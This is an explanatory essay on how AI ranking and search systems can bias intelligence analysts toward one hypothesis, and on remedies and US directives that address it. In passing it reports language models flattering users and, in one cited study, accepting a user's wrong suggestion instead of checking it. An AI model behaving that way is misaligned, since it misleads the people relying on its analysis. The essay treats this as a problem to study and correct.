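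Human advisers also flatter leaders and push their own opinions, as the dispute over Iraq suggests, so an assistant could be better than some of them. But a leader usually hears from several advisers with different careers and loyalties. If those advisers all prepare with the same model, the leader may hear the same assumptions from each of them.

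## Changing what the system searches for and ranks

Engineers can try to prevent one-sided evidence by changing the software that selects what analysts see. They can make the ranking more varied, search for each hypothesis separately, mix in items the ranking would have left out, check a sample of what the system withheld, or train it to predict a better target than clicks. Most of these changes require fairly few resources. It is hard to say how much they would help the State A analyst, because researchers have mostly tested them on other kinds of question.

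### Varied topics and varied evidence

The standard method of making a ranking more varied is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. It picks documents one at a time. At each step it gives every remaining document d the score

λ × Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s)

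and takes the document with the highest score. Here q is the query or the analyst's profile, and Sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The maximum is over the documents s already picked, so the second term penalises a document for resembling any of them. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the result is the ordinary ranking, and at 0 only the penalty counts. Carbonell and Goldstein recommended starting near 0.3 to survey a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to concentrate on the important parts. In their pilot study, four of five students chose MMR over ordinary ranking for a search task.

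Suppose the system has already picked a timetable for the exercise, published by State A's defence ministry, and λ is 0.5. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Report | Match with the analyst's profile | Match with the timetable | MMR score | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reprints the timetable | 0.90 | 0.96 | −0.03 | Exercise |
| Hotels near the border reserve rooms for foreign observers | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Exercise |
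| The army offers farmers compensation for damaged fields | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Exercise |
| Blood stocks arrive at the border | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Attack |

MMR rejects the reprint, which saves the analyst some time. It picks the hotel report next, and then the report about farmers if the two are not much alike. The analyst has reports on three different subjects, but all of them support the explanation that this is an exercise. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* points out that these methods measure similarity of content, which need not correspond to any principle of intelligence analysis.

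Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, found that when the candidate documents contained few near-duplicates, diversified ranking made the results less relevant and usually covered less of the evidence a question needed. It helped when the candidates were full of near-duplicates and the question needed several pieces of evidence. They propose diversifying only when the ordinary top results contain fewer distinct documents than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. Intelligence files may often meet that condition, since five cables can repeat one informant, but somebody has to estimate how many pieces of evidence a question such as "exercise or attack?" needs.

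A more direct approach is to balance the positions that documents take. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this with 210 questions on controversial subjects. They added factually correct but one-sided documents until these made up an average of 19% of the debate documents on each subject. A language model then answered each question using five documents. A second model scored the answers from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour), so an average near 0 means the answers as a group leaned neither way.

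| How the system chose the five documents | Average after adding documents in favour | Average after adding documents against |
|---|---|---|
| The five highest ranked | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| The five highest ranked, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| MMR | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Two in favour, two against and one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
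| The same quota, with the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The quota did better than MMR, though the difference was clear only for the documents arguing against. An instruction alone achieved little, presumably because it cannot supply documents that the model never receives. The quota added little delay, since labelling 20 documents on a graphics processor took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer. However, for roughly a quarter of the questions, at least one of the five documents had the wrong label.

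For the State A analyst, a larger problem is that this classifier detects positions, and much of the best evidence doesn't express one. A column predicting war clearly does, but a railway clerk's record of refrigerated blood doesn't, so the classifier would probably label the record neutral, and the record would have to compete for the single neutral place. *Analytical Search* (2026) argues that search systems should judge documents by their logical role and value as evidence, as well as by topic. To do that, the system needs the hypotheses the analyst is comparing as input.

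### Searching for and against each hypothesis

An assistant can run a separate search for each hypothesis before it answers. In the earlier example with five passages, the request for evidence of an attack matched the brigades' orders to return to barracks at only 0.18. A second search, for evidence of an exercise, might score 0 for attack, 3 for exercise and 1 for movements or supplies. It would match the orders at 0.96, so the assistant would find them.

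The blood report has a match of 0.32 with both searches and could still be far down both lists in a large database. The assistant therefore has to search for things that each hypothesis predicts, as well as the hypothesis itself, such as medical supplies, field hospitals and cancelled leave if State A is about to attack, and foreign observers and return dates if it is holding an exercise.

In *Breaking Past AI's Confirmation Bias* (2021), Shea, an engineer at MITRE, proposed two ways to find such search terms. One is to "widen the net" in repeated steps. The analyst runs a query, and a clustering program groups the results by their wording, which may reveal unexpected topics. A word-embedding model, which learns which words occur in similar contexts, then suggests related terms for the next query. A model trained on weapons reports will associate "mustard" with gas instead of ketchup.

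Shea acknowledged that the program may form groups around words that mean nothing to the analyst, and that someone often has to guess the number of groups in advance. The process also starts from the analyst's own queries, which still limit what it can find. An analyst who begins with "exercise" may need several rounds to reach "blood", or may never reach it. A current language model could suggest "blood" immediately, though it may leave out signs specific to State A's army.

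Shea's other proposal starts from a structured argument, in which the analyst breaks a hypothesis into steps and records the evidence for and against each one. The software then searches separately for each step, including the steps that would disprove the hypothesis. Shea acknowledged that analysts tend to avoid structured arguments because they take so much work.

Language models can now do some of that work. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and objections from documents and displays the links between them. The model can propose changes to the analyst's argument, but a person must accept each change before it takes effect. For State A, the claim might be that an attack is coming, and the evidence that blood has moved to the border. The assumption connecting them is that armies move blood when they expect casualties.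 Writing out that assumption suggests that it would be useful to search for medical drills in the nine earlier exercises.

### Whether language models use the contrary evidence they find

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether telling an agent to look for contrary evidence improves its answers. They wrote collections of 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events, so the models could not rely on memory. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Each agent could search or open documents up to eight times.

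Of the nine models with usable results, three (all Claude models) showed no detectable loss of accuracy from the wrong suggestion. The other six lost 15 to 44 percentage points, for different reasons. Two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find any of the contrary documents. Qwen3-Next sometimes found them but didn't open them. The other three usually opened at least one but still gave more wrong answers.

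Xiao and Yu then instructed the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. The GPT-5.6 models improved, but results for the others varied widely. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Change in how often it opened contrary evidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

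An agency that measured only how often its assistant opened contrary reports would have thought the instruction helped MiniMax M2.5 and did almost nothing for GLM-5. The agency would also have to measure accuracy, using its own model and questions whose answers it knows.

Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first in the search results also increased wrong answers in nine of ten models, by between 8 and 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one. The two conditions differed in other ways, but the result suggests collecting the reports for both hypotheses first and then giving them to the model together.

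Another method checks the answer after the model has drafted it. *CounterRefine* (2026) describes a system that uses the draft to search for contrary evidence, then keeps or revises the answer before the user sees it. If the underlying sources are one-sided, though, the check may reinforce an error in the draft. The analyst also couldn't tell a revised answer from one that had needed no revision, so the system should show what it changed.

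*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a system that offers something closer to a guarantee. It returns one set of passages supporting a claim and another set refuting it. A language model scores every passage, and the system includes those above a threshold. To set the threshold for refuting passages at the 90% level, for example, the system uses past claims whose refuting passages people have already marked. It chooses a score that the best marked passage reached for at least 90% of those claims. A new claim should then have at least a 90% chance of getting a valid refuting passage.

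The guarantee holds only if the new claim resembles the past ones and the initial search found a refuting passage. When Jenkins and Cardei tested a different collection of claims, the success rate fell as much as 12.7 percentage points below the target. A service could use the nine earlier exercises to set its threshold, but none of them was an attack.

An analyst could also ask the system for contrary evidence, which Stray expected in 2023 would soon be possible. But few people adjust the controls on real recommender systems, and those who do must first suspect that something is missing, so it seems better for the system to search for evidence on both hypotheses by default.

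### Adding items the ranking would leave out

Exploration means deliberately showing or collecting some items that the system does not rank highly. Its effect is easy to calculate for the earlier feedback loop, in which an analyst opened 60% of congenial items and 40% of the others. Suppose 20% of each feed now comes from a pool that is half congenial, and the remaining 80% still follows the analyst's clicks. If p is the congenial share of one feed, the share in the next is

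0.8 × 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)) + 0.2 × 0.5

The share stops changing when this equals p, so p² − 0.5p − 0.2 = 0 and p is about 0.76. Without exploration, the share would approach 100%.

| Share of the feed from the balanced pool | Congenial share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 59% |

A little exploration prevents the worst outcome, but a feed that is 76% congenial is still far from balanced. The designers could improve on this by having the system learn only from clicks on the balanced items and ignore clicks on the items it had ranked. The ranked part would then stay 60% congenial and the whole feed 58%, but the system would have far fewer clicks to learn from.

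The calculation assumes that someone can assemble a balanced pool, which requires knowing what each report supports. Choosing at random from all reports avoids that problem but wastes much of the analyst's attention. If 20 of 100,000 reports matter, an analyst who reads two random ones a day will find an important one about every seven years. Choosing from 500 plausible candidates that contain ten important reports would shorten that to about 25 days, but the candidates must come from a search that does not depend on the analyst's profile. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, choosing at random from the top 20 results helped less than MMR or the quota, presumably because one-sided documents had already filled much of the top 20.

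The equivalent for collection is to reserve some capacity for places the planning system ranks low. Suppose a service takes ten satellite pictures a day of State A and reserves two of them for 50 low-ranked sites, including the possible hospital sites. A fixed rotation would cover each site every 25 days, but State A might work out the schedule. Choosing two sites at random each day gives each one a 4% chance per day, so a hospital that stood for two weeks would have a 44% chance of appearing in a picture. Because the service would know each site's chance of being photographed, it could also apply the correction from the policing research.

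Reserving two pictures a day leaves fewer for the railway yards, which is a real drawback, especially in a crisis, when the yards may change hourly. A service might reduce the reserved share then, but a crisis is also when missing a hospital would do the most harm. The same principle would apply to intercepts, where the service would have to record some low-ranked channels in advance.

### Checking a random sample of withheld items

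An agency can measure what its filter holds back by having people read a random sample of it. Suppose they read 300 withheld reports and find none relevant. If a share p of all the withheld reports were relevant, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5% when p is about 1%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. (For any large sample with no relevant items, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.)

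If the filter has withheld 100,000 reports, one percent still allows for about 1,000 relevant ones. In the earlier example, the high threshold withheld roughly 100,000 reports, 14 of them important. A sample of 300 would miss all 14 about 96% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have to read about 19,000 reports, which would take about 320 hours at a minute each.

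Random checks are better at finding large failures. If the filter had wrongly stopped 5,000 reports that favoured an exercise, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. After about five hours' work, the agency would learn that the filter was biased and in which direction. In the ten-report example, this kind of one-sided filter turned even odds into 94%.

Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely can make the checks more efficient. The agency might read one in ten of the reports just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each relevant one as ten or 1,000 to estimate how many relevant reports the system withheld. It could also have a language model read all the withheld reports, but this model might miss the same unusual reports as the first filter, so people would still need to check a random sample of its rejections.

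The people doing the checks should not know which hypothesis the analyst prefers. They also need a broad definition of relevance, because a report of cancelled leave at a clinic may look trivial to someone who reads it without other reports.

### Training the ranking on analytic quality

*The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* proposes replacing part of the engagement signal with human judgements of quality. Reviewers would score a sample of the system's output using something like the IC Rating Scale, which people use to assess whether a report meets US analytic standards. A model would learn to predict these scores, and the recommender would use its predictions when ranking items nobody had scored. YouTube and Facebook already do something similar with users' survey answers.

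This addresses the problem with clicks more directly than a quota does, but it is hard to get enough good scores. *Better Together* describes an experiment in which 15 people scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against the official US standards. Individual scores were unreliable, even after training, but the reliability of the combined scores was good to excellent. The study recommends at least three raters per report.

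Three raters spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 daily feeds would need 500 hours. An agency would also have to decide whether to take ordinary analysts away from their work or create a special team. Those 1,000 feeds would provide far less data than the clicks the system collects, and few of them, if any, would come from the weeks before a real attack.

Combining scores removes much of the random disagreement between raters but not a bias they share. If all three expect an exercise, they may all rate a feed full of reports about it highly. Stray accepts that human feedback could at best make a system as unbiased as a careful analyst.

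It is also unclear what the reviewers should score. Official standards of good analysis, such as discussing alternatives, suit a finished report better than an intercepted call about diesel. Scoring items one by one could also miss one-sidedness, which is a property of the whole feed. Each of the six displayed reports in the earlier example might deserve a high score on its own. Stray suggests that people could instead rate a set of items, or their overall impression over a period of time. This seems better here, but it produces fewer scores for the same effort.

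### When the evidence really is one-sided

A quota that gives each side equal space can mislead analysts when the evidence favours one side. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking an attack and an exercise are equally likely, and there are ten independent reports. Eight favour an attack, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and two favour an exercise, each with a ratio of 1/2. Together, the ten reports make an attack 64 times as likely as an exercise, a probability of 98%. If the quota showed only two reports from each side, and the analyst took those four as a fair sample, they would stay at 50%.

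The objection is right about this use of quotas. Yang and colleagues designed their quotas for questions with no single accepted answer, but State A is either preparing an attack or it isn't. Their method also takes documents from further down the ranking when it lacks documents for one side, and some of these could be very weak.

But the objection doesn't rule out separate searches, because a system can ensure the analyst sees the best contrary evidence without implying that the two sides are equal. Beside the examples, it could state that they are two of the eight reports pointing to an attack and both of the two pointing to an exercise. If the reports are about equally strong, the analyst can use these totals to recover the 64 to 1 ratio. The totals should count independent sources rather than cables.

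The system should also show when a search has failed, instead of filling the gap with a columnist's guess. In Jenkins and Cardei's experiments, a weak scoring model could still produce sets that contained valid evidence at close to the promised rate, but it was worse at judging which side was right. An agency that installs a two-sided search therefore shouldn't assume that the same software can decide between the sides.

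### When an opponent plants the contrary evidence

State A could also exploit a system that always looks for contrary evidence. If most genuine reports point to an attack and the system reserves two places for reports of an exercise, a few planted reports might fill both. Under an ordinary ranking, the planted reports would have to compete with all the others. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, about one in five of the documents selected under the quota was still planted, because the quota balanced positions without checking where documents came from.

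Planted evidence can just as easily confirm what analysts already believe. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites Curveball, a human source who fabricated reports. A US commission found that virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from this one person. Contrary evidence existed, but people discounted or ignored it. A system that searched for it would have given analysts another chance to notice the problem.

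Possible deception makes a report less useful but doesn't usually make it worthless. Suppose an analyst sees orders giving troops a date to return to barracks during 60% of exercises and, without deception, before only 5% of attacks. Seeing the orders then divides the odds of an attack by 12. If State A plants such orders so often that the analyst sees them before 30% of attacks, seeing them still divides the odds by 2. The orders become useless only if they appear before 60% of attacks, and they suggest an attack only above that rate.

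The analyst therefore needs to know where each report came from and how easily State A could have faked it. Forging orders is easier than hiding field hospitals from satellites and keeping railway clerks from talking. Making some collection choices at random also helps, because State A can't predict which sites will be photographed and can't prepare them all. Analysts should treat evidence on both sides with equal suspicion, which the Army analysts in the 1989 experiment did not always do.

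### Which remedies have had a test on intelligence work

The public evidence for these remedies comes mostly from outside intelligence work.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Public test on intelligence tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified or balanced ranking | Experiments with general and controversial questions | None found |
| Separate searches for each hypothesis | Experiments with invented documents and public fact-checking data | Early tests of related tools |
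| Exploration | Simulations and calculation | None found |
| Random checks of withheld items | Standard sampling theory | None found |
| Ranking trained on quality ratings | Similar methods on commercial platforms | Only of the ratings, not of the ranking |

The closest test of a related method is the experiment with ten remote-sensing specialists, in which tracing an argument step by step made them less likely to see support for false hypotheses. Vink and colleagues included an intelligence scenario only to demonstrate their program, and the four experts in their study worked in consulting, product development, law and immunology. MITRE's wider search was only a proposal in Shea's paper.

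*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) reports an early test of language models on intelligence analysis. Several families of models had similar trouble with the reasoning, and organising the evidence was a major challenge when it didn't fit in one prompt. Preliminary tests of OpenAI's o1, then new, showed substantial improvement. Models have advanced a great deal since, so these failures are a poor guide to what an assistant can do now.

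The most relevant official project is IARPA's REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). According to IARPA's *REASON* page, the software would work somewhat like a grammar checker, suggesting further evidence, "including contrary evidence", while an analyst drafts a report. Research teams had to submit proposals by May 2023, and IARPA planned nearly four years of work. A separate team was to test whether the software helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. IARPA's description of the programme includes no results from those tests.

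## Changing how analysts and agencies use the results

Balanced searches and random checks change what reaches the analyst. Agencies can also change what analysts do with that material and what they have to write down. They should evaluate such changes by whether judgements become more accurate, because users' opinions are a poor substitute. What the imagery analysts in Hood's study said about relying on the AI did not match their answers, and people may dislike a method because using it keeps reminding them that they could be wrong.

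### Writing down a view before seeing the machine's

An analyst can record a judgement before looking at the system's. In the State A case, the analyst writes down a probability of attack, say 40%, and the main reasons for it. The analyst then opens the system's assessment and writes down a second probability.

Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's answer lets the analyst reason without being influenced by it. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, reasoning first made people less likely to accept a wrong assessment. The record also lets an editor see how much the machine's answer changed the analyst's judgement, which the final judgement alone wouldn't show.

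An agency could use such records to find out whether its system helps. For example, analysts could answer 200 practice questions to which the agency knows the answers, each before and after seeing the system's answer.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 128 | 12 |
| Wrong at first | 30 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, so the system is useful, even though it led analysts to abandon 12 right answers. These figures don't show whether writing down the first view helped. To find out, the agency needs a second group of analysts who see the system's answer straight away. That group might even do better overall, as in the medical comparison by Cabitza and colleagues.

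Analysts who commit to a view may also find it harder to give up. This may have happened to the Army analysts of 1989, who named the enemy's likely route before they saw the reports. A probability is presumably easier to revise than a flat judgment of "exercise", especially if the analyst also notes what would change it. But people can give up a stated view quickly, as many analysts did in the October 2026 trial.

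Another difficulty is that a recommender influences analysts long before they write anything down. After a month of one-sided morning notices, the analyst's own estimate of 40% already reflects the filter. A colleague who doesn't use the same feed could supply a more independent first estimate, or the service could start from the nine earlier movements that turned out to be exercises.

### An AI that argues instead of recommending

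Most systems that advise people recommend an answer. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this role with two others that human advisers sometimes play.

| Role | What the AI showed in the experiment | What it might show the State A analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender | The most likely answer, and the words in the text for and against it | "Probably an exercise", with reasons |
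| Analyser | The words for and against every answer, with two answers marked as likely | Evidence for and against both an attack and an exercise, without a conclusion |
| Devil's advocate | Only the words against the person's own answer, and one alternative to consider | The case against whatever the analyst has just written |

The researchers recruited 140 participants online, and each sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, saw the AI's contribution and then chose again. Some had an AI that was right about 90% of the items and others had one that was right about 65%, and participants knew which one they had. People in a pilot study got about 80% right alone, so one AI was more accurate than they were and the other was less accurate.

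With the better AI, people's final choices were most accurate when it simply recommended an answer. With the worse AI, they were most accurate when it acted as the analyser, but the difference was statistically significant only against the devil's advocate. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a weak AI should analyse instead of recommending, but it gives some reason to think so. On the items the weak AI got wrong, people's final choices were wrong less often when it analysed than when it recommended an answer.

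The devil's advocate also reduced this kind of error with the weak AI, but it made people end up wrong more often when the AI's own answer was right. It objected to every choice, including those that matched the AI's own answer, and participants were reluctant to keep using it at either level of accuracy. An agency that judged the three roles by satisfaction alone would have rejected the devil's advocate without learning that it prevented some mistakes.

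A critic that objects to everything conveys no information by objecting, so only its arguments can help. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the arguments lead an analyst to abandon 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An analyst who starts out right 80% of the time then loses 8 percentage points of accuracy and gains 6. One who starts out right 60% of the time loses 6 and gains 12. At these rates, the critic helps anyone who starts out right less than 75% of the time. This may partly explain why the devil's advocate did badly on an easy task, and it suggests that a critic would help more with judging State A's intentions than with counting vehicles.

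The experiment is small, with just over 20 people in most of its six groups. The better AI was wrong about only two of the 20 items, so the findings on how people handled its mistakes rest on those two items. The task was also far from intelligence work, since everything a participant needed was in the paragraph on the screen. The AI argued by highlighting words, whereas a current language model can write a persuasive case in full sentences, which could make a critic either more useful or more misleading. Every participant chose before seeing the AI's contribution, so the experiment can't show whether it would be better to see that contribution first.

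Ma and colleagues suggest letting the AI's role depend on how confident it is about each case. It would recommend an answer when confident and set out the arguments when it isn't. For State A, it might give the number of tanks in a picture but offer only arguments about what the tanks are for. This depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. A system whose data includes nine exercises on this border and no attack could be very confident that no attack is coming when one is.

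A critic also needs evidence to argue from. If it reads only the six displayed reports from the earlier example, five of which favour an attack, it has just one exercise report to use and may have to rely on speculation for the rest of its case. It would do better to run its own search, outside the analyst's profile, before it objects. Raman said in 2025 that the CIA already uses generative AI to suggest counter-assumptions to analysts' arguments, but did not say what material the AI draws on.

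### Context, warnings and alerts

Many AI products carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. That may not be enough. In the experiment with coloured balls, knowing only that some draws were hidden barely helped the students. Enke's short reminder did help, but the participants already knew the filter's rule. A warning apparently works best when readers have the information they need to act on it.

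For the State A analyst, that information would accompany the morning notice. The system could show that its 12 items come from 3,400, that 60 of the 3,400 concern the brigades, that 35 of those 60 point to an exercise, and that satellites have covered only half of the likely hospital sites. The analyst could then correct for the selection, at least roughly. The counts would contain errors because software still mislabels which side a document supports, so someone would have to check a sample.

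The system's record on similar questions is also useful context, provided it includes misses. "Right in 95% of alerts" would reassure an analyst without showing how many important reports produced no alert. Training may not help analysts notice such misses, since it did not reduce errors of omission in the cockpit experiments.

Software could also monitor an analyst's searches and alert the analyst when they become one-sided. Suppose it labels each search as looking for signs of an attack or signs of an exercise, and sends an alert when at least 15 of the last 20 are the same kind. An analyst who sends 80% of searches in one direction would trigger it about 80% of the time. One who divides searches evenly would trigger it by chance about 4% of the time, so if 300 such analysts each did 20 searches a week, about 12 would get a false alert each week.

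The harder problem is deciding what an alert should measure. An alert based on search terms would flag an analyst who searched for field hospitals, because that looks like a search for signs of an attack. But the search is a good test, since finding no field hospitals would be strong evidence against an attack. It would be better to check whether the analyst has opened the strongest available evidence for each hypothesis.

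The alert should probably also include that evidence. Leung and Urminsky had more success with broadening the results than with prompting people to correct for their own narrow searches. If the brigades' return date appears beside the message "your searches favour an attack", the analyst can read it immediately instead of having to decide what to do next, perhaps ten minutes before a deadline.

### What the analytic standards require

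All these methods depend on someone choosing to use them, so agencies also rely on rules. For US analysts, the main ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the office has since amended. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine more detailed standards of "tradecraft", the methods of the profession.

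Several of these address one-sided evidence directly. Analysts must consider contrary information and watch for the influence of existing judgements. Their reports should assess plausible alternative hypotheses and list signs that would make each more or less likely. They should also describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception, and explain what makes a judgement uncertain. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a citation whenever a judgement, an alternative hypothesis or a level of confidence depends on a source.

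An analyst could follow nearly all of this and still mislead the minister. For example, the State A analyst might write a report from the six displayed items without knowing that a filter has held back four others.

| What the standards ask for | What a reviewer would find in the State A report |
|---|---|
| The quality of the sources | A description and a citation for each of the six items |
| Significant contrary information | A fair discussion of the one item that favours an exercise |
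| Plausible alternatives | An exercise, with two signs that would make it more likely |
| The degree of likelihood | "Very likely", with the analyst's reasons |

The directive ties such phrases to ranges of probability. "Very likely" means 80 to 95%, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55%. The filter raised the analyst's estimate from 50% to 94%, which moved the report from "roughly even chance" to "very likely" without any visible lapse by the analyst.

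The report falls short of the standard that analysis should draw on all relevant information available, but a reviewer who reads only the report cannot see this. Each agency must regularly evaluate its reports against the standards, and ODNI conducts its own reviews and sends the findings to Congress. Both programmes examine finished products. The directive also tells analysts to identify critical gaps in their information, but they can identify only the gaps they know about.

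This is a limitation of reviewing reports, but the standards still have some use. An analyst who takes seriously the duty to examine alternatives might search for evidence of an exercise and find the missing reports. The analytic ombuds, an official independent of the agencies' management, also takes complaints about bias. But someone has to suspect a problem before either the search or the ombuds can help.

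### What the AI directive adds

In August 2024, before the US agencies had a common directive on AI, the Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard asked whether AI could meet the analytic standards and called for an update to make clear who is responsible for the analysis. ODNI addressed that responsibility in a separate document, Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, signed on 17 January 2025. It makes intelligence staff responsible and accountable for the analysis they derive from AI, and requires that they be able to review and challenge an AI's findings, and reject or replace them when appropriate.

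Agencies must also keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable, list their models in a registry, audit their systems periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance. Where relevant, they must design AI so that analysts can meet the analytic and sourcing standards.

Agencies can waive minimum risk-management practices if they report the waiver within three days. Most of the directive doesn't cover unmodified AI products that anyone can use for free on the same terms. A State A analyst who puts an unclassified question to a free public chatbot may therefore be outside most of these protections, though the analytic standards still apply.

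People who receive intelligence data must know, for instance from a watermark, when AI produced or "substantially influenced" it, unless secrecy or operational reasons prevent this. That phrase clearly covers a language model's summary, but it is less clear whether it covers a report that a person wrote after reading 12 items picked by a recommender. If it does, most reports will soon carry the mark, and a minister will learn little from it. The minister would learn much more from a sentence such as "software selected the reports behind this judgement, and nobody has checked what it left out".

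The AI directive refers readers to the analytic standards for guidance on analytic bias. Those standards apply to how analysts use evidence, while the AI directive's audits cover the system's performance and compliance. Neither directive requires anyone to measure how much contrary evidence the system withheld. The agencies could close this gap without a new directive, because "performance" is broad enough to include the results of random checks on withheld items. An agency would only have to decide that a recommender performs badly if it hides the evidence for one side of a question.

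Accountability alone won't close this gap. Martin describes how decision-makers delegate to analysts, and recommenders add a second delegation, from analysts to software. The AI directive still holds the analyst responsible. That works if the analyst read the blood report carelessly, but analysts can hardly answer for missing a report they never had a chance to read.

### Keeping a record of the work

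Some writers want the standards to cover more of the steps before the finished report. An undated opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, proposes extending them to the data an AI used, the analyst's prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. Another article in The Cipher Brief points out that the alternatives an analyst considered usually aren't passed on with the report, and suggests that AI tools could log them.

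Such a log would record what the analyst asked, which the sourcing rules miss because citations record only what the analyst used. Federal News Network reports that ODNI has also standardised how agencies cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, but an editor who sees that an analyst used an assistant still doesn't know what the analyst asked it. With a log, the editor could see that the analyst asked for evidence of an attack six times and for evidence of an exercise once. The log would also show who first suggested comparing the 900 vehicles with the average of all nine exercises. The October 2026 trial showed that analysts' own accounts of this are unreliable.

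Editors would need time to read the logs, or software to summarise them. Analysts who expect an editor to read every prompt might also stop trying out unlikely ideas. A record of the hypotheses a service has considered and rejected would be valuable to State A, as the November 2026 breach of an open-source system suggests. These problems seem to be reasons to restrict access and to keep full logs for only some reports.

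Agencies haven't settled how analysts should use AI output. Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said analysts were already experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite it, according to another article in The Cipher Brief.

### The price in time

Agencies bought these systems largely to work faster, and nearly every remedy slows them down. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," the CIA's director said in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). The analytic standards also require analysis to arrive in time for its readers to act on it, and even a balanced assessment of State A's brigades fails that requirement if it arrives after they have crossed the border.

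The remedies can use up the time an agent saves. In the October 2026 trial, the median time was 25 minutes shorter with the agent. If writing down a first estimate took 10 minutes and answering a critic took 20, these steps would use up the whole saving. The comparison favors the remedies more when the system sorts incoming material, since no analyst could have read the thousands of reports without it.

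Whether an exchange with a critic is worth the time depends on the question. Suppose a 20-minute exchange corrects, on balance, one judgement in 40. Each correction then takes about 13 hours of analysts' time, which would be far too much for routine vehicle counts but very little for a warning of invasion.

Much of the extra work need not fall on the analyst just before a deadline. Software needs only seconds to count what a notice left out, and a separate team can sample withheld reports during a quiet week. A critic can run its searches while the analyst is still writing. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that AI can now test alternative hypotheses at scale, which would reduce the work further, but it gives no data on how well AI does this. The analyst still has to read and think about the contrary evidence, which is hard to do quickly.

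Pressure for speed may also have effects that no single report reveals. In *Judgment Under tempo*, an essay in the CIA's journal, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms which reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson thinks these pressures come from how the systems work rather than from anyone's intention, and that they rarely show up as immediate errors. If so, an agency that measures only immediate errors could conclude that its remedies are a waste of time. Edmondson argues from professional experience, and figures on how judgements have changed would make the argument easier to assess.

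Rushing may harm junior analysts most. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that writing with AI can reduce the exchanges with mentors that teach them to think analytically. A new analyst on the State A desk who has had few of these exchanges will also have less to write down when asked for a first view.

Edmondson wants analysts to choose their "posture" explicitly. One practical way is to decide, when a question arrives, how much checking the answer needs. The State A analyst could send the minister a quick answer at nine, stating that it rests on 12 selected reports, and a second in the afternoon after searching for contrary evidence. The standards already require reports to explain how a judgement has changed since the previous report. The minister may act on the first answer and never read the second, so this arrangement works poorly when the decision is due at ten.
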